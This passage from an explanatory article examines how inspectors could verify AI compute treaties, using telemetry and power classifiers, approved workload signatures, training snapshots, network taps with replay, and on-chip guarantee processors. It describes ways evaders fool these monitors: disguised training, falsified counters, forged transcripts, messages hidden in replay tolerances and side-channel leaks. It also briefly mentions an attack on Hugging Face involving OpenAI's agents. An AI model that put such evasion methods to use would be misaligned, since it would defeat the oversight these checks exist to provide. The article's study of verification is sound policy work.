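Every job in the dataset was AI training. The software had to identify which of 26 known networks a job was training, but it never had to distinguish training from inference or from a weather simulation. Nobody tried to mislead it either. Choosing among 26 options is harder than choosing between two, so the result shows that a chip's sensors carry a lot of information about its work. But it doesn't provide an error rate for the decision an inspector would face.

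The figure may also slightly overstate how well the software works. Some jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues split the 19,481 GPU recordings individually, rather than by job, between the set used to build the software and the set used to test it. Recordings of the same job could therefore end up in both sets.

Heim and colleagues cite the 95% accuracy figure but warn that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that real customers' software and equipment would vary more. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a company has to report its suspicions to a regulator.

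### Tests of training against inference

Experiments in 2026 came much closer to the inspector's problem. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's to the latest data-centre chips. The runs included training, inference and other heavy computing such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Every second, they read nine counters built into the chips. Their software correctly classified 98.2% of the 30-second recordings as training or non-training, and mistook 3.06% of the non-training recordings for training.

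They also tried to fool the software with 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the software after each round. It caught every disguise once it had seen examples. When they withheld examples of one family at a time, the software was right 92% of the time on average, but only 43% of the time for the hardest family. That family came from a round in which the evader could study the inner workings of an earlier version of the software. Training spread over several chips in one server was harder to hide, and the software caught at least 99.6% of it. This favours inspectors, since any run large enough to matter needs many chips, though the largest test used only eight.

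These results depend on accurate counter readings, which an operator could falsify if it controls the software on its chips. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes timing and memory tests that do not rely on the manufacturer's counters, but these tests mainly indicate how busy a chip is.

An inspector can avoid the counters by measuring electricity from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise at the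 end of each round, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters. During this step the chip mostly waits for memory, and its power briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, again withholding each from the software before testing it. The software caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so this result is weak evidence that the rule would help catch a new one. All four disguises slowed training, by between 28% and 69%.

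Putting a sensor on every chip would take a lot of equipment at a site with 100,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues studied a single meter for a whole facility, taking at least two readings a second. When training was not disguised, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, and 1% of recordings without a large training run set off a false alarm. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. With a full day of data, the method detected 87% of the runs disguised this way. Using that disguise in a small real training run nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

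But the facility was a simulation, and the researchers had to devise their own model of how inference uses power. They also assumed that one training run dominated the site. The method detects a regular cycle, which other kinds of work also have. For example, a company testing a finished model on a large batch of questions might produce a similar pattern without doing anything wrong.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion, which was about right at the time. Several small tests now exist. None used measurements from a real data centre with thousands of chips, and the evaders were researchers rather than a government with a strong reason to cheat. Scher and Thiergart, who do consider governments, think that classifying work from measurements such as power is likely to be difficult, but more feasible if inspectors can temporarily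 see the code. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads a run across several sites, because each site's signals reflect only part of the work.

### Matching activity to approved signatures

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have also suggested starting from the permitted work. An operator declares what a cluster will run, such as a particular chatbot. Inspectors get temporary access and record how the chips behave while running it. They then monitor the chips from outside, using the recordings as approved signatures, and investigate any departures.

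Unlike looking for signs of training, this doesn't require inspectors to collect examples of forbidden work or predict how someone might disguise it. It also makes cheating harder, because the hidden work has to resemble one specific chatbot running on one specific set of chips.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found no earlier test of the idea using signals from outside the chip, so he ran one on a single H200 with a very small language model. His software learned from recordings of approved work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) to score how unusual each five-second stretch of activity was. He set the alarm level using separate recordings of approved work, and the monitor raised an alarm when three of five successive stretches scored above it. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the approved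 work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method depends on the quality of the recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor signalled an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. Other errors were harder to spot. With one faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. Inspectors can check for such a fault by running some training themselves. In this case, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training. That check doesn't expose every kind of corrupted recording, so inspectors would have to control the recording session closely.

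Even a perfect match is only evidence that the chips are doing the same kind of work as they did during the recording. It does not show who the customer is, what the subject is or what happens to the answers afterwards, so a developer could still save an approved chatbot's answers to train a new model.

A mismatch is ambiguous too, because a software update or a new version of the model could change the signature. Scher and Thiergart leave open how long signatures stay stable and how narrowly to define each one. If signatures are very narrow, inspectors might have to return after every update, while broad ones would make it easier for other work to pass as the declared work. Nuclear inspectors also compare a plant with its declaration, but uranium enriched to 4% has the same proportion of uranium-235 in any plant and any year, whereas an AI signature may apply only to one combination of model,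 software and chip.

### Most alarms may be false

Accuracy in a laboratory can be a poor guide to the value of an alarm, because forbidden work would probably be rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The classifier has a *sensitivity* of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of forbidden jobs, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of permitted ones. The share of alarms that are real is

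real alarms ÷ all alarms = (100 × 0.95) ÷ (100 × 0.95 + 99,900 × 0.05) = 95 ÷ 5,090

or just under 2%. The next table compares this with a classifier that has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.9%.

| | 95% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden jobs flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Permitted jobs flagged | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.9% | 49% |
| Forbidden jobs missed | 5 | 5 |

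Cutting the error rate on permitted work to one in a thousand still leaves about half the alarms false. Alarms are still informative, because a flagged job in the first column has about a 1 in 54 chance of being forbidden, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a job picked at random. An alarm is therefore a reasonable basis for a follow-up check but a very poor one for an accusation.

The error rates in the 2026 experiments lead to similar results. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of the recordings that the software labelled as training were training, but so were most of the runs they tested. If their error rates applied to whole jobs and only one job in 1,000 was forbidden, about 3% of alarms would be real. Kimpson had one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each chip produced false alarms at that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, though one alarm is too few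 to establish a rate. Inspectors could combine readings from many chips before acting, but no experiment has yet shown how well that works on a large cluster.

Inspectors could raise the share of alarms that are real by ignoring small jobs. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs use enough chip-hours to matter, and that all 100 forbidden jobs are among them. The original classifier, with 95% specificity, would then produce 95 real alarms and 45 false ones, so about two-thirds would be real. In this example, counting chip-hours would raise that share more than a fifty-fold reduction in false alarms would. The gain disappears if the forbidden work is split into many small jobs that look unrelated.

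Testing every flagged job again with a different method also helps. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it would cut the 5,090 alarms to about 340, of which 90 would be real. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a batch of test questions with a regular rhythm could cause errors in both a power-meter test and a network-tap test.

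### The 1963 argument over inspections

American and Soviet diplomats faced the same kind of problem in the test-ban talks, because an underground test could look like an earthquake. Earthquakes are common in parts of the former Soviet Union, and a government breaking the ban would probably have set off only a few explosions, so most suspicious tremors would have been earthquakes. The diplomats accepted that instruments would sometimes be wrong and argued about how many tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on site.

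The United States had once asked for as many as 20 visits a year. It lowered its demand to seven as American scientists got better at identifying earthquakes and concluded that the Soviet Union had fewer than they had thought.

To illustrate how much seven visits would have added to the Soviet offer of three, suppose there were 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random.

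| Secret tests among 70 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 37% | 68% |

Inspections under either quota would probably have missed a single test. Seven inspections would have seriously deterred a series of tests, which a country would normally need to develop a new weapon. Whether that was enough depended on how much a government could gain from one successful violation, which could not be determined from seismology.

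The same reasoning applies to AI compute. Suppose an agreement allowed 200 follow-up checks among the 100,000 jobs in the earlier example. If inspectors picked 200 of the 5,090 alarms at random, they would expect to find about four of the 100 forbidden jobs. With the more specific classifier, they could check all of the roughly 195 alarms and would find 95. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 100% would add at most five more. When inspections are limited, the false alarm rate on permitted jobs therefore matters most. Checking a false alarm also means sending foreign inspectors into a data centre that is complying with the agreement, and a government that receives enough of those visits may stop allowing them.

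A large training run lasts for weeks and gives inspectors thousands of chances to notice it, whereas a nuclear test is over in an instant. This is why the disguise that hid most of Kimpson and colleagues' five-minute recordings usually failed within a day. A fairly weak detection test could be enough for an agreement if inspectors repeated it often and waited for the evidence to accumulate before raising an alarm.

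The comparison with 1963 is least encouraging for follow-up visits. Inspectors investigating a suspicious tremor could drill for radioactive debris, which would remain underground long after the explosion. At a data centre, inspectors arriving a week after an alarm might find the same chips running permitted work, and would have to rely on the operator's records to learn what the chips had been used for.

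## Can a data centre prove what it computed?

Inspectors could rely more on an operator's records if the operator could not alter them and inspectors could test them by repeating some of the work. Computing is unusually easy to repeat, whereas a nuclear reactor's past operation cannot be rerun. If a developer claims that a model produced a particular answer to a particular question, anyone with the model, the question and the right software can run the calculation again and compare the results.

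Most proposals use a *cryptographic hash* to stop the operator from rewriting its records. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. A developer who sends inspectors the hash of a file has *committed* to that file without revealing its contents. If the inspectors ask for the file later, they can hash it and compare the two strings to tell whether the file has changed.

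### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used hashes to design a system for catching large training runs that break agreed rules. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

During training, each chip holds some of the model's parameters in its memory. Every round changes them, so their values at any moment depend on the starting values, the data, its order and the settings. Another run is extremely unlikely to produce the same values by chance, so Shavit's design uses them as a fingerprint of the run.

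1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip pauses the work, copies the parameters in memory and hashes them. It stores the hash where the developer can't change it, while the developer keeps the copy.
2. The developer keeps a *training transcript* for every run. This contains the data in order, the settings, and *checkpoints*, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
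4. For each hash, the developer identifies the run it came from and provides a hash of that run's transcript.
5. On a cluster that both sides trust, they rerun a few stretches of training. Each starts from one checkpoint and should arrive very close to the next.
6. If it does, inspectors use the transcript to check the rules. They can add up the FLOP, search the data for forbidden material, see how much of the run was reinforcement learning, or test the finished model's abilities.

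The snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model before each one. A developer who can't match a snapshot to a transcript fails the check. As in nuclear safeguards, inspectors don't need to find out what the unexplained work was for.

Inspectors would need to check only a small share of chips to catch a large training run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses some of them to do 10²⁵ FLOP of forbidden training in 30 days. Even at full speed, this takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the total. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so about 95% of those chips would record at least one during the month. A chip chosen at random has about a 3.7% chance of holding evidence, so inspecting 62 chips gives a 90% chance of finding some.

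Snapshots count only if they were taken after the run passed the limit, since the developer could lawfully have stopped before then. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the calculation therefore applies to a run that reaches 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. By Shavit's figures, catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at a company with 100,000 chips would take about 770 inspections a year, while catching runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000. Watching for 10²⁵-FLOP runs among ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

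### Faking a transcript

The replay in step five comes from Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model themselves. It was meant to expose someone who had copied a finished model and invented a training history for it. But a developer cheating on an arms agreement would have the real transcript to work from, and might be willing to spend more on a fake than on the original run. Researchers have found ways to fool the 2021 version. Shavit suggested defences against some obvious tricks but left the design of a secure replacement as an open problem.

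A developer might report one long run as ten short ones, each starting where the last finished. Inspectors could require every run to start from random values generated from a short declared number, and check that the values match it. A developer might also make up a transcript afterwards to fit the snapshots. To prevent this, inspectors could demand a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain.

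That defence doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data as it trains. This was a minor gap in the design in 2023, but reinforcement learning is now a central part of how developers build leading models.

Shavit also found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots, so the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer let inspectors monitor. Chips already sold may lack the security features needed for trustworthy snapshots, and a state might secretly disable these features in new ones.

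### Recording the traffic instead

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that does not rely on the chips. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, wants engineers to be able to add it to existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. In the draft, Cankaya assumes that the two sides are rival governments with the best hackers in the world.

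The system records what goes into and out of a group of servers. For a single question to a chatbot, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The question arrives over an optical fibre. A splitter, which is just two strands of glass fused together, sends a copy of the light to a simple device called a network tap.
2. The tap hashes all the traffic in both directions and sends the hashes to the inspectors and the developer. It doesn't interpret the traffic.
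3. The developer stores the traffic itself and writes a list of what each stretch contains, such as a question, an answer or a file transfer.
4. Later, inspectors pick some hashes at random. The developer delivers the matching traffic to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
5. These computers check the traffic against the hashes and replay the work, running the declared model on the question to see whether it gives the recorded answer.
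6. If it does, other software checks whether the work was allowed. The inspectors receive only the verdict, so the developer's secrets stay in the building.

If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the developer may have lied about the model or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate.

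Replay would provide much more detail than a power meter. Cankaya argues that totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of chips doing inference, reveal little about whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Replayed answers are text, and Cankaya suggests having AI models read them because the system might screen millions of samples a day, too many for people to read. The models would have the same trouble as human readers in telling a defender's questions from an attacker's.

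The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can run a chatbot on their own, exchanging only questions and answers with the outside. A training run may spread over a whole cluster, so inspectors would have to draw the boundary around all of it or tap the extremely fast links inside. Cankaya recommends starting with inference and testing finished models until the method for replaying training is ready. That first stage would do little to reassure a government worried about a secret training run.

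Nobody has built the whole system. The unsolved problems listed in the draft include developing a hardwired device to strip hidden messages from network traffic and proving that simple splitters work on the fastest links in real conditions.

### Does a replay give the same answer twice?

Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and gets 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

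An AI chip splits each large sum into many pieces. The order in which it combines them affects rounding and depends partly on the *batch size*, the number of requests it is processing together. The same question can therefore give slightly different numbers when the service is busy. If a replay doesn't match the original, a dishonest developer can blame rounding.

A commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that this makes exact replay far harder than it sounds. Every part of the system would have to behave identically each time, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and the handling of data. One unpredictable component or software update could break the match. Honest and cheating developers alike would have to give up many of the techniques that make their systems fast. The commenter expected serious work to move to unmonitored hardware.

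Cankaya (2026) replies in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of the apparent randomness is only missing information. Cankaya ran a range of language models on two widely used inference programs without changing either program. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. Separate chips of the same type gave identical results, even at different hosting companies.

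The exception was a program for certain compressed models, which lets the chip add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Switching to another program for the same calculation fixed this.

Batch size is the only item in that list that changes while a service is running. A developer could record it as one extra number for each pass through the model. Alternatively, developers could write software whose results don't depend on batch size. One attempt at this reduced the chips' output by about 20%, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has since reported doing it with very little loss of output.

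Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need the same chips as the developer. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a small model with four billion parameters, and one covered a full pass through it. The program is a proof of concept and isn't built for speed.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) offers some independent support. It tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for search engines, and found that repeated runs gave identical results but that results varied with batch size and processor type. In one compressed format, a result could also change by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch, compared with about 0.0000001 at full precision. To replay such a model exactly, inspectors would need the whole batch, not just its size.

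After Cankaya's reply, the commenter accepted that exact replay of inference is less of a burden than it had seemed, but did not accept this for training. *OVIG* (2026) also describes exact replay of training as difficult to deploy in systems that developers have optimised for speed. Its method instead compares gradients and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment. Shavit's design also allows a small mismatch between checkpoints.

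Approximate replay is probably good enough for some rules. An inspector who wants to know whether a run used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't need to match every parameter to the last digit. But a cheat can exploit any tolerance, for example by hiding a message in the small differences between an answer's expected and actual numbers.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most advanced prototype for training. After every training step, the software calculates a short fingerprint of the model's parameters and adds it to a chain of records, each tied to the one before. It also saves the full state before a step so that it can replay randomly chosen steps exactly. Changing only a few parameters would almost certainly alter the fingerprint. To keep the fingerprint unchanged, a developer would have to change many parameters at once, which a replay is more likely to catch.

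Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to two billion parameters. For the largest, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. This answers part of the commenter's objection that spot-checking training takes a lot of computation because each step depends on all the earlier ones.

But Liu and Sharma built the system so that researchers could check one another's papers for problems such as test questions that had slipped into the training data. To keep it fast, they rely on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour. It is reasonable to assume this of a scientist publishing a paper, but not of a government.

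### How many segments to replay

Replaying everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so inspectors would sample. Suppose a developer divides its declared work into equal segments and a fraction *f* of its declarations are false. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − *f*. If inspectors replay *k* segments, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one false declaration is

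1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 1% of segments false and 300 replays, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Segments replayed | Chance of catching at least one if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Three hundred replays work about as well for a billion segments as for a million, which is why Cankaya can promise in the draft to keep the overhead low.

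But 1% of a large company's work is a lot. In a company with 200,000 chips, it is the output of 2,000 chips, which could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at full speed. Inspectors can reduce the share that might go undetected by repeating the checks. With 300 replays a day, they would do 9,000 in a month and almost certainly catch a developer who lied about just 0.1% of its segments throughout that month.

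Inspectors can also concentrate on suspicious segments. Proof-of-Learning prioritises the steps in which a model's parameters changed most. *ReplayAudit* (2026) deals with companies that pay someone else to adjust a model. It groups the steps by measurements recorded during training, then samples at random within each group so that a cheat cannot work out which steps will go unchecked.

The formula assumes that a replay always detects a false segment and never flags an honest one. If a fault made one honest segment in 1,000 fail, 10,000 replays would produce about ten false alarms, as many as the true alarms from a developer who lied about 0.1% of its work. The commenter on Cankaya's draft warned that a patient cheat could hide among such errors until inspectors got used to ignoring them. This risk is the best argument for exact replay, which would leave fewer innocent explanations for a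 mismatch. Exact replay wouldn't help with the AI models that classify text as forbidden, since they can misclassify a perfectly replayed answer.

*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct while revealing almost nothing else about it, might eventually replace replay. They are slow to produce: Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which normally takes well under a second. They could still be useful because inspectors would only need to check a sample of a company's declarations. By Cankaya's estimate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of a 200,000-chip company's declarations were false. However, current proofs don't reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

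### Is the declared work all the work?

The formula's most important assumption is that the developer has declared everything. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips. It reports truthfully on 8,000 and claims the other 2,000 are idle, but uses them to train a secret model. None of its declared segments is false, so *f* is zero, and so is the chance of catching it by replay. Iraq's declarations before 1991 were incomplete in the same way.

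Inspectors could try to account for all of a data centre's computing capacity, as they do for plutonium. If each of the 10,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, all of them could do 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. An honest developer might declare only 10²⁵, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. That leaves about 60% of the capacity unaccounted for, whereas the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a reprocessing plant. Inspectors could narrow the gap by timing a replay on the same equipment to see how long the declared work should have taken. Cankaya proposes a similar check that compares declared work with a simulation of the hardware, but had no published results to cite.

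Inspectors could also leave no room for hidden work by filling a server's spare memory with random data, then asking for pieces of it at very short notice. A server that had deleted the data to make space for a secret model would have to fetch it from elsewhere and answer late. Filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network.

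A power meter on the building could help too, since Kimpson and colleagues designed theirs to find training hidden behind declared inference.

Hidden work is of little use until someone gets the results out, so monitoring outgoing traffic with network taps offers another kind of protection. Cankaya wants nearly all of that traffic to be reproducible from the declared work. A cheat might then try to send data by radio or through the power lines. According to the draft, such leaks could realistically be held below a few thousand bits per second, but not stopped completely.

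At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 50 years. Smuggling out a 500-token answer of two kilobytes would take 16 seconds. Limiting the leak rate could therefore make secret training nearly pointless, provided that guards also stop anyone from carrying out a disk, but it would do little to stop someone who needed only a few secret answers.

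None of this covers a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agrees that chip tracking is essential but leaves it out of the design.

### Meters and guarantee processors

Some engineers want to build the record-keeping into the chips themselves. Ansari compares three ways to do this.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and communication. Reusing them would be the cheapest option, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them the easiest option for a cheater to defeat.

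Petrie has proposed scattering thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works. If the allowance reaches zero before an outside authority renews it, the block shuts off part of the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for protection against attackers who read secrets from the chip's power use or disrupt the chip with sudden voltage changes.

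The most ambitious design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor, called a guarantee processor, in a sealed case with the AI chip. Every instruction and piece of data would pass through the guarantee processor, which could keep a signed record of how many operations the chip performed and on what data. It could also account for all of the chip's time, which might let a developer prove that the chip did not run a particular computation. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Ansari found no published estimate of how much this checking would slow the chip down.

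A plain meter provides much less information than a guarantee processor, because a total count of operations doesn't show which ones went into the same model. To learn that, inspectors need the kind of record that FlexHEG or a training transcript would supply.

Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. Some appear twice in the table because an easier version is closer to use than a harder one.

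| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records; workload classification; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud customers; export controls; licences based on reports |
| Near-term | Workload classification against evasion; customer identity checks; chip location by software; chip registry | Commercial systems by which a chip proves what software it runs | Limits on networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking |
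| Needs research and development | On-chip metering | Secure areas inside chips; proof of training; FlexHEG; chip self-reports that resist a government | Off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | | Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Limits on networks built into the chip; political agreement on remote disabling |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into hardware, are also the least mature. Physical inspection is the main exception. One study Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, chips with these mechanisms would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034.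 By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the mechanisms everywhere.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature, and some are already dated. Ansari put proof of training under research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes, but Liu and Sharma built a prototype five months later. That rating now looks too low for cooperative developers and small models. It still seems right for a treaty between rivals, since nobody has shown that the method works when a government controls the data centre. The list does not include Cankaya's network taps, which are attractive mainly because they could avoid the wait for new chips.

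Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A government's laboratory could probably alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical, and the IAEA already relies on seals that show tampering instead of preventing it. The greater danger is a flaw that a government secretly adds during design or manufacturing, because it would affect every chip.

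### How such a record differs from an isotope ratio

Americium builds up in separated plutonium whether or not anyone keeps records, but a hash exists only if somebody had already installed a tap or logging chip and it was working at the time. In 1991 inspectors could learn about years of secret enrichment in Iraq from dust on ruined equipment. They would probably find nothing comparable in a data centre that had never had taps.

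Rounding errors are the closest thing to a natural trace that researchers have found. Cankaya points out that they depend on the hardware and software that produced an answer, so they could expose a false claim about which chips were used. They can also reveal how many requests the chip was processing at the same time, which might expose a hidden request. But in Cankaya's tests they revealed nothing about what the other requests were. When the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, even the number of requests stopped affecting the result. The trace survives only in the outputs, which the developer can delete.

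Monitoring equipment is also harder to trust in a data centre. The IAEA can take a nuclear sample away, divide it among several laboratories and measure it with its own instruments. A network tap or guarantee processor stays for years in a building owned by the party under suspicion. In this respect, computing records are more like the IAEA's seals and cameras than its isotope measurements. But inspectors can measure plutonium again after a seal breaks, whereas if a tap fails for a week, they can't recover that week's work from the chips.

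A replay could show inspectors the exact text that went into and came out of a model, whereas an isotope ratio only narrows down how someone processed the material. Inspectors still couldn't learn the computation's purpose from the replay. In the attack on Hugging Face, a replay could have reproduced every command that OpenAI's agents sent, but inspectors would have had to ask Hugging Face whether it had agreed to receive them.

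## What would inspecting data centres reveal besides compliance?

A record detailed enough for inspectors to replay a data centre's work would also contain the model, its training data and the customers' questions. A rival government would want all of these for reasons unrelated to the agreement, so an inspection system can fail by revealing too much as well as too little.

### Transparency against security

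Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind is what inspections reveal besides compliance. Inspectors who come to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or how weak the rest of the army is. They think this explains the lack of agreements better than the usual explanation, which is that states fear secret cheating. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but few states offer to.

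In their model, one state might arm in secret, while another watches it and rewards it for holding back. In slightly simplified form, a deal holds only if

[p + t × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, after which everyone knows about it, and t is the chance that monitors notice an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the watched state would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to get them. The left side is the watched state's expected loss from being caught cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

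Suppose that p is 10%, G is 100 and k is 1, so that the temptation is 9. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Chance of detection (t) | Value saved by the deal (S) | Expected loss from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 30% | 20 | 7.4 | No |
| Inspections that reveal little else | 80% | 20 | 16.4 | Yes |
| Inspections that expose other weaknesses | 80% | 10 | 8.2 | No |

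S falls in the last row because the inspecting state has learned things that would help it in a war. That state now has less to lose by breaking the deal, so it will give up less to keep the deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods of rivalry that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a broad limit on arms would have required, because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. After 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it was no longer hiding weapons but believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not be confident that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. An agreement that treats refusing inspections as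 a violation, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea, may therefore sometimes punish a state for protecting an unrelated secret.

### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe use the same trade-off to explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. They score each technology on distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability, or how easily states can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, depends on four attributes. The first is physical difference, such as the heavy guns and armour that a battleship has and a cargo ship lacks. The second is how far military and civilian developers use the same equipment and methods. The third is deployment, since an army may keep its version in different places or operate it differently. The fourth is how long it takes to convert the civilian version into a military one, because a slow conversion gives other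 states longer to notice. When distinguishability is low, an agreement requires more monitoring.

A technology is more integrated when it has more uses in the armed forces and the economy, and when people can easily add others. Integration makes it riskier to let inspectors in. A factory that makes drones for farmers may share parts and methods with several military drones that the agreement doesn't cover, and an inspector would see all of those parts and methods.

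The two properties give four combinations.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections would reveal a lot, but states can often do without them. Example: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States must inspect closely, and can afford to. Example: nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where states would have to inspect closely but cannot afford to. Examples: cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

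Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. They judged that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

Long-range rockets are one of the five that changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and wanted to inspect missile sites and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it was putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American analysts could tell the two apart in satellite photographs, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. This shows that distinguishability can improve, although nobody designed this change to help verification.

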